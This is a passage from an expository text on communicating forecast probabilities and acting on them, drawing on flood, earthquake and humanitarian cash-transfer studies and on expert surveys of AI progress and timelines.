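Conflicting warnings can undo some of the benefit of good advice. In another of Weyrich's surveys, about 1,200 people in Switzerland saw pairs of rain warnings. Their intention to take precautions averaged 3.88 out of 5 when the two warnings agreed, and 3.56 when both the maps and the content conflicted. This drop is nearly as large as the gain from adding impacts and advice to the thunderstorm warning. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different scenarios, but a weather service might gain as much by coordinating with other forecasters as by rewriting its own messages.

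### Whose threshold the advice applies

According to Weyrich, weather services leave out advice partly to avoid being called paternalistic. Advice applies one action threshold to everyone who receives it. A carer who would have to leave a patient alone to follow it may have good reason to refuse, and the forecaster can't know this.

A warning without advice still depends on the forecaster's judgement that the risk is high enough to justify issuing it. It also leaves the hardest part of the decision to people who may have only minutes to make it and no experience of the hazard. The case for direct advice is strongest when lives are at risk and an inexpensive action suits nearly everyone, and weakest when the cost of acting varies widely, as it does among farmers and firms.

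Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving the probability together with the advice, which made players more likely to follow the advice in LeClerc and Joslyn's salting game. They can also match the advice to what people have to lose:

> There is a 20% chance that winds on Saturday night will be strong enough to bring down trees and overturn caravans. Everyone should check the forecast again at 6 pm on Friday. If you live in a caravan, arrange now to sleep somewhere else.

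Checking the forecast takes almost no effort, so it makes sense even at a very low probability. Moving out for a night takes more, but people in caravans also have far more to lose. This wording is untested, but it resembles what Taylor and colleagues propose for unlikely but severe events, which is to describe the most likely scenario, mention that worse is possible and explicitly tell people to keep checking for updates. Updates matter because the advice reflects the forecaster's best judgement at one moment, and the right action may change as the storm develops.

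### Testing the whole message

A complete message would contain the scenarios, the probability and impacts of each, and advice on what to do. Each of the main experiments tested only some of these parts.

| Experiment | Probability | Weighted scenarios | Impacts | Advice | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeClerc and Joslyn's salting game | Varied | None | Same fine for all | Varied | Choices in a game |
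| Casteel's tornado warnings, in *Communicating Increased Risk* | None | None | Varied | Same for all | Choices in an imagined role |
| Weyrich and colleagues, thunderstorm | None | None | Varied | Varied | Intention |
| Taylor and colleagues, wind | In words | None | In words | None | Intention |
| Weyrich and colleagues, phone app | None | None | Varied | Same for all | Reported plans and actions |

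None of them combined all four parts. Taylor and colleagues came close to testing a probability with impacts, but they expressed the probability in words instead of numbers and gave no advice. The Kaikōura statement contained weighted scenarios and advice, but everyone received the same version.

The combined effect of probabilities, impacts and advice may differ from the sum of their separate effects. A householder who has advice may not need the probability, or the probability could make the advice more believable. Three scenarios, each with its own impacts and instructions, might also be too much to read on a phone. In the thunderstorm survey, impact information added 0.12 points more with advice than without it, but this difference is about the size of its standard error, so the survey, though fairly large, could not show whether impacts and advice reinforce each other.

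A full test could compare forecasts that give no probability, a single probability or weighted scenarios, each with and without impact information and with and without advice, for a total of 12 versions. About 800 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of impact information or advice as small as 0.2 standard deviations. About 3,100 would be needed for the same chance of detecting a change of that size in the effect of impact information when advice is added.

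The Swiss app shows that researchers can randomly assign real warnings and recruit that many people in one winter. They would also need to contact participants again after the storm, because many of those who answered beforehand could report only what they planned to do. In severe weather, withholding advice that might save a life would be wrong, so everyone would have to receive it, and the researchers could vary only the probabilities, scenarios and impacts presented with it.

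## How organisations decide in advance when to act

A flood agency can understand a probability and still not act on it. Someone must have the authority to call out crews or spend money, and that person will have to answer for the decision if the river stays low. Some organisations therefore agree in advance what they will do when the forecast probability of flooding reaches a given level.

### Why professionals wait

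The European Flood Alert System sends national flood agencies ensemble-based alerts several days before a possible flood. Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues visited 25 forecasting centres and interviewed 69 forecasters, civil protection officials and policymakers in 17 countries to find out how the agencies used these alerts (*The European Flood Alert System and the communication, perception, and use*). Forecasters generally welcomed the alerts as a reason to watch a river more closely. But in most cases, an alert alone did not lead them to prepare further or to warn the public or the emergency services earlier.

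Forecasters may also see uncertainty differently from the scientists who design ensembles. Demeritt, Cloke and colleagues found signs of this when they had small groups of European flood forecasters work through data from real events. An earlier interview study, *Challenges in communicating and using ensembles in operational flood forecasting* (Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues, 2010), found that forecasters often doubted whether the people they served could use probabilities properly. Agencies also differed in how they viewed false alarms and who they thought should take the blame for a bad forecast.

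Blame matters because the cost-loss rule covers costs to the whole organisation, but one person usually makes the decision. The council with the 20% threshold saves money on average by putting up its barriers at a 30% chance of flooding, but its duty officer gets none of that saving. An officer who calls out the crews has a 70% chance of having to explain a wasted night's overtime. An officer who waits for the official flood warning has followed procedure, even if the town floods. The officer may also have no budget for early action, since emergency funds often become available only after someone has declared an emergency.

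Kox, Gerhold and Ulbrich (2015) surveyed 161 members of Germany's emergency services for *Perception and Use of Uncertainty in Severe Weather Warnings*. Most understood well how uncertain forecasts are, but they tended to avoid basing decisions on low probabilities. Better training in probability may therefore change little unless procedures also change.

Legal risk can also cause delay. Before Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, Ray Nagin, the mayor of New Orleans, asked the city's lawyers whether it could be liable for closing hotels and other businesses. A US House of Representatives inquiry, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), concluded that he and the state governor had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but put off a mandatory evacuation until 19 hours before. Another obstacle was that many residents had no car.

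### L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for several months before April 2009. A local technician alarmed residents with unofficial predictions based on radon gas, and on 31 March the national civil protection department brought its commission of scientific advisers to the city for a meeting. Before it began, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should have a glass of wine. At the meeting, the scientists said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule one out.

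A magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people on 6 April. Some relatives said that victims who would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor stayed indoors that night because of the official reassurance.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk badly and given false reassurance, though many reports described the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

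De Bernardinis's explanation was wrong as well as too confident. Small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one, and a swarm of them slightly raises the chance that a large one will follow. That chance is usually too low to justify evacuating a city, but it may be high enough to justify spending a night outdoors after a strong tremor, at least for people in old stone houses. The scientists could have published their estimate, and officials could then have explained separately why they were not ordering an evacuation and what residents might do instead. When an official gave both the science and the reassurance, residents heard that there was no danger, which the scientists had not concluded at their meeting.

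After the earthquake, the Italian government appointed an international commission under the seismologist Thomas Jordan. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), recommended that authorities set out openly, in advance, which precautions they would take at which probabilities.

### Forecast-based financing step by step

Humanitarian agencies have developed this idea furthest. In forecast-based financing, an agency commits money before a disaster and releases it when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold. Payments and other help delivered this way are called anticipatory action. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, used the method on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes and evaluates the scheme.

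1. Choose the impact. WFP wanted to stop very poor households going hungry in an extreme flood. It chose a river flow of 100,000 cubic metres per second, which the Jamuna reaches about one year in five.
2. Set the probability and lead time. Preparations would begin when forecasts gave more than a 50% chance of that flow for three days running, ten days ahead. Payment would follow if the five-day forecast put the river above 20.35 m, which is 0.85 m over the government's danger level.
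3. Agree the actions. Each household would get 4,500 taka by mobile phone, about two weeks' spending on food. The Anticipation Hub, an information platform for agencies that do this work, puts the sum at $53.
4. Place the funds. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund agreed to pay before there was any flood to respond to.
5. Release them when the threshold is crossed. The river forecast crossed the first threshold on 4 July, and WFP began telephoning the 40,000 households on its list to check their details. The forecast crossed the second on 11 July. The first payments went out on 14 July, and 23,434 households eventually received money.
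6. Record what followed, including any action taken "in vain", meaning that the flood did not come. The agency needs these records to check whether the threshold is in the right place.

On average, households got the money about a week before the water peaked in their village. In the 2019 floods, cash from the same UN fund arrived about 100 days after the peak.

### Working out a trigger

An agency can test a threshold on past forecasts before it commits any money. In a hypothetical example, an agency has forecasts for 100 rainy seasons, 20 of which brought a severe flood, and is considering whether to pay out at a 50% or a 30% chance of flooding.

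| Threshold | Payouts | Followed by a flood | In vain | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 2 |

The 50% threshold has a hit rate of 70% (14 of the 20 floods) and a false-alarm rate of 5% (4 of the 80 seasons without a flood). The lower threshold raises these rates to 90% and 15%. A donor may care more about the share of payouts that no flood follows, which rises from 22% to 40%. Reports sometimes call this share the false-alarm rate too, so readers should check whether the figure is a share of the seasons without a flood or of the payouts.

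Lowering the threshold catches four more floods but also triggers eight more payouts when no flood comes. Suppose each payout costs $500,000. The money still helps poor families without a flood, so the agency might count only half of it, $250,000, as wasted. The eight payouts would then waste $2 million, so the lower threshold is worthwhile if early cash brings a net benefit of more than $500,000 in each extra flood. The fund would also need to be larger, since average spending would rise from $90,000 to $150,000 a season.

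Few agencies have 100 seasons of forecasts. If a 20-season record includes four floods and the trigger caught three of the floods, the measured hit rate is 75%, but the true rate could be from about 19% to 99% (the 95% confidence interval). A donor should treat a hit rate from such a short record as a rough guide and expect the threshold to change.

### What early cash achieved in Bangladesh in 2020

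WFP could pay only households with a working account at one mobile money company, bKash, so Pople and colleagues drew their comparison group from households on the same lists whose bKash accounts were inactive, blocked or missing. Ten to 12 weeks after the transfers, they telephoned 6,803 households that WFP had chosen to pay and 2,235 that it had not. The last row of the table comes from a smaller survey two months later.

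| Outcome | Households without the transfer | Difference with the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action before the flood | 53% | +5.7 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +3.9 points |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 2.03 | +0.38 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18 points |

The households that WFP paid also lost slightly less property and livestock (0.07 standard deviations). These effects are modest, but the payment covered only two weeks of food in a flood that lasted more than a month.

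The largest effect, a 62% reduction in hunger, is also the least certain, because people were recalling hunger from five months before. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) had put the reduction at 36%. Adults in households that were paid were eating significantly better in the five-month survey but not in the three-month one, while the benefit for children had disappeared by five months.

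Households did not receive the transfers at random. The paid households had slightly more schooling, and the team had no data on either group's income before the flood. People without a working account might also be less organised in ways that affect how they cope with a flood. The team found similar effects on welfare among respondents with no schooling, which makes education an unlikely explanation but does not rule out other differences. The transfer may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60% of the comparison group reported receiving a warning.

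This comparison measures the effect of getting cash early rather than not at all, but an agency that will send money anyway needs to know whether early cash does more good than late cash.

### Early cash against late cash

In Nigeria in 2022, researchers randomly assigned 1,450 households to receive $400 either in late July, before the floods, or in November, after them. The International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) reports that the early group took more precautions, such as harvesting early and storing food, and invested more in livestock and farm equipment. In December, 94% of each group had an acceptable diet, and well-being did not differ significantly between the groups.

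The survey's timing favoured the late group, which had received its money only a month earlier. Researchers did not interview anyone during the flood, when early cash should have helped most. The late payment also came about two months later than planned, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, so the trial compared early cash with unusually slow relief. The evidence on coping is also mixed. The research brief reports that early cash reduced harmful measures such as skipping meals, but on its summary index 59% of the early group and 64% of the late group counted as food secure.

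*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of early and late cash at several points. It randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to one or the other, with payments of $115 per household in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. Everyone received a flood warning, so any difference should come from the money. The late payments arrived about six weeks after the flood peak in Nepal and a month after in Bangladesh.

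The first survey took place before the late group was paid. Across the two countries, the share with an acceptable diet was 4.2 percentage points higher in the early group than in the late group, and an index of coping measures such as skipping meals was 7% lower. Life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher, about the same as in the 2020 study, and symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.10 lower. The differences in diet and mental health disappeared after the late group received its money. Christian and colleagues count the result as a pure gain because the early group was better off for several weeks and no worse off afterwards.

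In Bangladesh, researchers could check whether the early benefit had worn off, because a third set of villages had to wait two months for the money. In mid-August, about six weeks after the early group was paid, people in that group still ate better than people in the third set of villages.

Only the Bangladeshi payments came before the flood peaked, and by just two days. In Nepal the river peaked on 9 October 2022 and payments began on 11 October, so the trial there tested very fast relief. The Nepalese households still benefited, which suggests that an agency could achieve much of the gain without a forecast, by paying quickly once a flood is under way. A forecast is more useful for steps that people must take before the water arrives, such as moving cattle.

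All these studies also took place in years with a severe flood. They therefore measure the benefit of paying before a flood, but not the cost of paying when no flood follows or of paying the wrong villages. Christian and colleagues chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, whereas relief agencies normally wait to see who has been affected. An agency choosing between the 50% and 30% thresholds would have to estimate these costs itself.

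### The Nankai Trough advisory

Japan has tied advice for millions of people to a much smaller change in probability. Great earthquakes occur along the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast. Under a scheme begun in May 2019, the Japan Meteorological Agency issues an advisory or a more serious warning when the chance of one rises above normal (Fukushima, 2024, *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024 against Nankai megathrust earthquakes*). In December 2018, Japan's Cabinet Office published a report on how governments, companies and residents should respond in each of three cases.

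The agency issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. The seismologist Naoshi Hirata put the chance of a larger earthquake in the following week at about one in several hundred, and the chance of a great Nankai earthquake within 30 years at 70 to 80%, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. In the official guidelines, the weekly chance in such a case is about 0.4%. The 30-year figure, spread evenly, is about 0.1% a week, so the risk had risen roughly fourfold but was still very low.

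Under the guidelines, people were to carry on with daily life while checking their emergency supplies, evacuation routes and furniture. Many found this puzzling. Fumio Kishida, the prime minister, cancelled a trip to Central Asia, and some towns closed their beaches at the height of the summer holidays. Some express trains stopped running or slowed down, tourists cancelled bookings and some shops sold out of water. The Star's *Japan ends megaquake advisory on Nankai Trough disasters* (2024) reported that the advisory ended on 15 August without a great earthquake.

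Five days later, Ohtani and Hayashi began an online survey of people who had heard about the advisory (*Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*). The table gives the answers of 2,800 respondents in seven at-risk prefectures, who could choose more than one action.

| What people did | Share |
|---|---|
| Got information from television | 47% |
| Checked stocks of food or fuel | 27% |
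| Nothing | 25% |
| Checked their emergency bag | 23% |
| Talked to their family about an earthquake | 19% |
| Bought food or fuel | 15% |
| Secured furniture | 6% |
| Slept in a safer part of the house | 5% |

Ohtani and Hayashi conclude that the advisory did little to encourage preparation. They point to a survey from a year earlier, in which nearly 60% said they would check their emergency bag if told there was an 80% chance of a great earthquake. But the chance in August 2024 was 0.4%, so the comparison doesn't show that people failed to do what they had intended. Someone who already had water and a packed bag could also reasonably have done nothing.

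The low figures for furniture and sleeping arrangements are harder to defend, because those precautions take little effort and could save a life. Many people also greatly overestimated the danger. About 30% told Ohtani and Hayashi they had put the chance of a great earthquake within the week at 50% or more. In a University of Tokyo survey during the advisory, 30% expected a large earthquake and another 45% expected a smaller one.

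More households had stored drinking water than a year earlier (65%, up from 53%), but the deadly Noto earthquake of January 2024 may explain some of the increase. Nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted the agency to issue such advisories again, although about half of them also wanted more explanation beforehand.

Closing a beach is much harder to justify than moving a bed. If a week's closure would lose a resort ¥100 million, a 0.4% chance of disaster justifies closing only if the closure would prevent more than ¥25 billion of harm when the disaster happened. That might be true of a crowded beach with no quick route to high ground. At a beach where swimmers could reach safety in time, marking the route and testing the loudspeakers would make more sense.

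*Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (Asia News Network, 2025) reported that the government had decided to revise the guidelines because of this confusion. The Cabinet Office later added a distinction between "special preparations" and a review of everyday preparations, which is reproduced by Safety tips, an information service for travellers. Advance evacuation is required only at the higher alert level, and only for residents who might be unable to escape a tsunami in time.

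### Automatic triggers and human judgement

An automatic trigger saves time because nobody has to argue about money while the river is rising. It also protects the person in charge, who can point to a rule that everyone accepted months earlier. That removes much of the reason for the delays Demeritt and colleagues found among flood agencies.

A rule can cover only what its designers foresaw. At Grand Forks in 1997, a trigger based on the forecast crest would have been as wrong as the forecast. The Jamuna scheme relied on one gauge for villages whose floods peaked at different times between mid-July and early August. A forecaster who knows that a gauge has failed, or a local official who knows that a bank has already given way, should be able to intervene. The danger is that managers with the power to stop a payout can also use it because they are nervous, without a good reason.

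Whether crossing a threshold triggers action automatically or a person makes the final decision should depend partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Telephoning households to check their details is cheap, and cash sent before a disaster that never happens still reaches poor families, so both suit an automatic trigger. Evacuating a hospital can kill patients, so someone who knows the building and the roads should make the final decision. Anyone who sets a threshold in advance has to make this choice, including AI developers that tie safeguards to what a model can do.

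An agency can combine agreed triggers with managers' judgement by letting the agreed action go ahead unless a named manager gives a written reason to stop it. It can then score these decisions like forecasts. Suppose managers stop ten payouts when the forecast chance of a flood is 60%. If floods follow in only one or two of the ten cases, the managers probably knew something that the forecast left out. If floods follow in about six, they had no useful extra information, and the agency should make it harder to stop a payout.

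## How forecasts of AI progress are stated as weighted scenarios

People who forecast AI progress publish much the same kinds of forecasts as weather and earthquake forecasters. They weight a few scenarios for what AI will be able to do, and make conditional forecasts of what would follow. They also publish AI timeline forecasts, which spread probability over the dates when AI might reach a defined capability. But no physical model produces these probabilities, and few of the outcomes are known yet.

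### Where the probabilities come from

Many forecasts of AI progress come from expert panels. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics.

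Forecasting platforms take predictions from anyone and combine them into one figure. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two sceptics, cites a Metaculus forecast in which more than 1,300 people together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by results in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. The sceptics accept the 96% but think that passing these exams shows little about how AI will affect the economy.

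Trend models extend a measured quantity into the future. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In April 2026 the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Reaching 8 hours requires about 2.4 doublings, which would take 10 months if the length doubled every four months and 29 months if it doubled every year. The forecast depends mainly on which doubling rate the modeller chooses and how long that rate lasts.

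Panels and trends can give different answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance of task length reaching 8 hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. The median expert also expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Together, the experts' two medians imply that task length will more than double in eight months, then take up to four years to more than double again. The experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model.

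A weather ensemble is a set of runs of a physical model. An AI forecast may instead combine the opinions of a panel, or runs of a trend model under different assumptions. Experts also read each other's forecasts, so agreement among 50 of them may reflect a few shared arguments. Weather forecasters can correct an overconfident ensemble against thousands of past cases, but nobody can yet do this for forecasts of AI in 2030 or 2050. A superforecaster's record on elections and wars is only indirect evidence of how well they can forecast AI.

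### Three scenarios for 2030

The fullest example of weighted scenarios for AI is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey, which took eight hours on average, described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

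| Scenario | Freelance software work | Research | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | It writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | They unload dishwashers in some homes, with occasional help |
| Moderate | It can do almost all jobs that take up to five days | It helps teams make rapid improvements, for instance to solar cells | They do this in any US home, as fast as most people |
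| Rapid | It outperforms every human freelancer | It cuts years of research to months or days | They work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI can do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The table shows the average weight each group gave each scenario.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
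|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups look similar, but people within them disagreed widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

Respondents estimated the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts most often picked, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The weights can therefore total 100% even if none of the scenarios proves accurate. A world with almost no further progress would still count as "slow", so that scenario's 38.6% weight is not the probability that robots will be unloading dishwashers. One critic of an earlier survey with the same scenarios thought even the slow one required a lot of progress in AI, and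 put the chance of reaching it by 2030 below 0.1%. Gainford and colleagues used a similar rule when they assigned each radar observation to the nearest rainfall scenario.

The weights also depend on who answers and what they have read. Before giving their own weights, respondents saw the average answers of an earlier panel (about 30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid), which may have drawn their answers towards those figures. When LEAP asked its members about the same scenarios in February 2026, its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% weight, twice that of the median economist in the main study. The panels had different members, and LEAP's answers came later on average, so the comparison cannot show whether opinion had changed.

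### Growth and jobs in each scenario

Respondents then forecast the US economy under each scenario and without assuming any of them. The table gives the economists' median forecasts of annual economic growth and of the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. That rate was 62.6% in early 2025.

| Forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed | Weighted average |
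|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| Participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 57.6% |

The last column multiplies each conditional forecast by the economists' average weight for that scenario and adds the results. For growth in 2025–29, this gives

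0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5

If the scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, the overall average is the sum of the scenario averages, each weighted by its scenario's probability. The same rule need not hold for medians. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of 2% growth and a 20% chance of 10% growth. The average is 3.6%, but the median is 2%, and it would still be 2% if growth in the less likely scenario were 30%.

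Group medians add another complication, because each may come from a different person. In this invented example, three forecasters all expect 2% growth without rapid progress, and each gives an overall forecast consistent with their own weights.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 3.0% |
| B | 20% | 4% | 2.4% |
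| C | 50% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Median | 20% | 4% | 3.0% |

Combining the median weight with the median conditional forecast gives 2.4%, but the median overall forecast is 3.0%. The gap of 0.7 percentage points in the economists' participation forecasts for 2050 could arise in the same way. That gap equals about 2 million people at today's population, so an overall forecast calculated from published medians is best treated as approximate.

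Some of the gap may also come from inconsistent answers. The researchers asked experts to review these answers, then dropped any in which the overall forecast was still outside the range of the three conditional forecasts. An expert who put 90% on rapid progress could pass this test with an overall forecast close to their forecast for slow progress.

The weights make little difference to the growth forecast. If the economists doubled their weight on rapid progress to about 30% and reduced the other two in proportion, expected growth in 2025–29 would rise only from about 2.5% to 2.6%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Many economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Among all the experts, differences between the rapid scenario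 and the rest account for only about 5% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2025–29. This calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it leaves out any disagreement over which of the two is more likely.

The conditional forecasts are also very uncertain. In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists' combined distribution for participation in 2050 runs from about 45% at the 10th percentile to about 65% at the 90th. The low end would be far below anything the US has experienced, and the high end would be above today's rate.

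The study's most quotable result is that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 than slow progress. The researchers multiply the difference between the slow scenario (59.2%) and the rapid one (55.0%) by about 270 million adults, which gives 11 million, and round down. They warn that the two scenarios may differ in more than AI. A newspaper that reported "economists expect AI to eliminate 10 million jobs" would omit both that warning and the condition that progress is rapid, to which economists gave a 14% chance. Averaged over all three scenarios, the loss compared with slow progress is about 4.4 million jobs.

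### A predicted share reported as a probability

In a 2025 white paper on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. A footnote described a third question, about the probability that the panellists would choose it.

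A critic showed how far apart the answers could be. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert is 90% sure that most panellists will recognise it. If it doesn't, the expert still sees a 20% chance that the panel will call progress rapid. The probability of a "rapid" verdict is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The question about shares is harder still, and few people would work out the best answer in the middle of a long survey. Suppose the expert expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. The average share is again 36%, which is the best answer if the survey scores squared error, as LEAP does. If it scored absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%.

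By the same reasoning, an expert who held these views of the panel and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The 90% and 20% are invented, so this doesn't show that the experts held such a low figure. Many may have given their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster on the panel said he had done. The published 23% could therefore mix answers to different questions.

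The LEAP team corrected the three passages, and the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The team defended the design, arguing that the panel's votes in 2030 will be recorded, whereas nobody can score a private belief about whether progress "was rapid". Asking about the whole panel also guards against a stubborn expert who would call any outcome rapid. The team added that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, and the critic agreed that it affected only one of 18 questions.

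Surveys need a question that someone can score, but one question can't measure both what experts believe about AI and what they expect other experts to think. The critic suggested asking for the belief directly and adding a second question for scoring. That seems better, since most readers want to know what the experts themselves believe. The economic study replaced the share with a probability, but it still asked about a panel's verdict, so the gap between 23% and 36% could arise there too.

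### A condition lost in a headline

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top tenth of that occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050.

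The heading above this result in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives 2050 as the median but omits the condition, which is stated in the text below. A reader who stops at the heading will think experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives the overall chances, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%.

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
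|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they again combine medians. A heading could avoid the problem with a single unconditional statement, such as "Experts see about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050".

### One detailed story and a broad distribution

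*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, describes in detail how AI might automate AI research. This is one possible path, and the detail can make it seem more likely than it is, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

The year in the title of AI 2027 is earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and had moved to 2028 by publication, while Lifland's was 2031. One author explained that changing the date would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft, and that the story was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view. The same author thought it reasonable to set a scenario in the most likely year, even if that year came before the median, as long as the authors were open about it.

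The most likely year in a forecast can easily come before the median year. Someone planning a project step by step might estimate four months but expect it to take six, because something usually goes wrong. No single delay is likely enough to include in the plan, but together the possible delays push back the expected finish. Readers who saw only the scenario could not tell how much delay its authors expected.

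Kokotajlo has since published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, has a median of 2030 and gives an 80% chance of a date between 2027 and some time after 2050. Divided by US presidential terms, it becomes a set of weighted scenarios:

> Before the current term ends in January 2029: 28%. During the next term: 35%. During the one after that: 13%. Later: 24%.

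These scenarios don't overlap, and their probabilities add up to 100%. They give an official more to plan with than the single year 2030 would.

The later medians made some readers worry about credibility. Many news outlets had reported 2027 as a firm prediction, and one reader expected the public to conclude, once the year had passed, that people in technology were always wrong. Another replied that it can be prudent to warn of a serious risk that might arrive early, even if its chance is below 50%. The medians moved by two or three years, which is small compared with a range of more than 20, and they referred to slightly different capabilities. In the snow experiments, revising a forecast reduced trust less than being wrong did, but those experiments did not test a forecast with a year in its title.

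Kokotajlo's range is one reason some people argue for "broad timelines". Well-informed experts disagree about when AI will transform the world, so anyone confident in a narrow range must assume that many equally capable people are wrong. Even forecasters known for short or long timelines usually give wide, overlapping distributions. On this view, a planner should spread probability over several decades instead of joining the "short" or "long" camp.

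A minister who is very unsure when AI will transform the world cannot plan only for the most convenient date, just as a mayor whose town has a 20% chance of a volcanic eruption next year cannot plan as if there will be none. Nor should the minister wait for certainty, which may come only when the change is under way. But projects that take years can still be worthwhile. If AI has a one-in-five chance of transforming the world within five years, a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

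Critics of this advice accept the broad distribution but would still concentrate on early dates, because they think fewer people are working on AI's risks now than will be later and that the danger is greater if AI arrives soon. Kokotajlo's weights are 28% for the current presidential term and 72% for the later cases. With those weights, an hour spent preparing for the current term is the better choice if it would do more than about 2.6 times (72/28) as much good in that case as an hour of longer-term work would do in the later ones. Such figures are guesses, but they show that two people can agree on the distribution and still choose different work.

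A broad distribution can also be too vague to help, like a forecast that always gives a 30% chance of flooding. The strongest argument for broad timelines is that they guard against false precision, but forecasters still have reason to look for evidence that would narrow the range.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a range of scenarios without weights. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply. A government can look for policies that work in all three scenarios, but it can't tell whether the experts consider acceleration a remote possibility or close to an even chance. As with the unweighted climate emissions scenarios, some readers will supply their own weights, and many may give each scenario about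 a third.

### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

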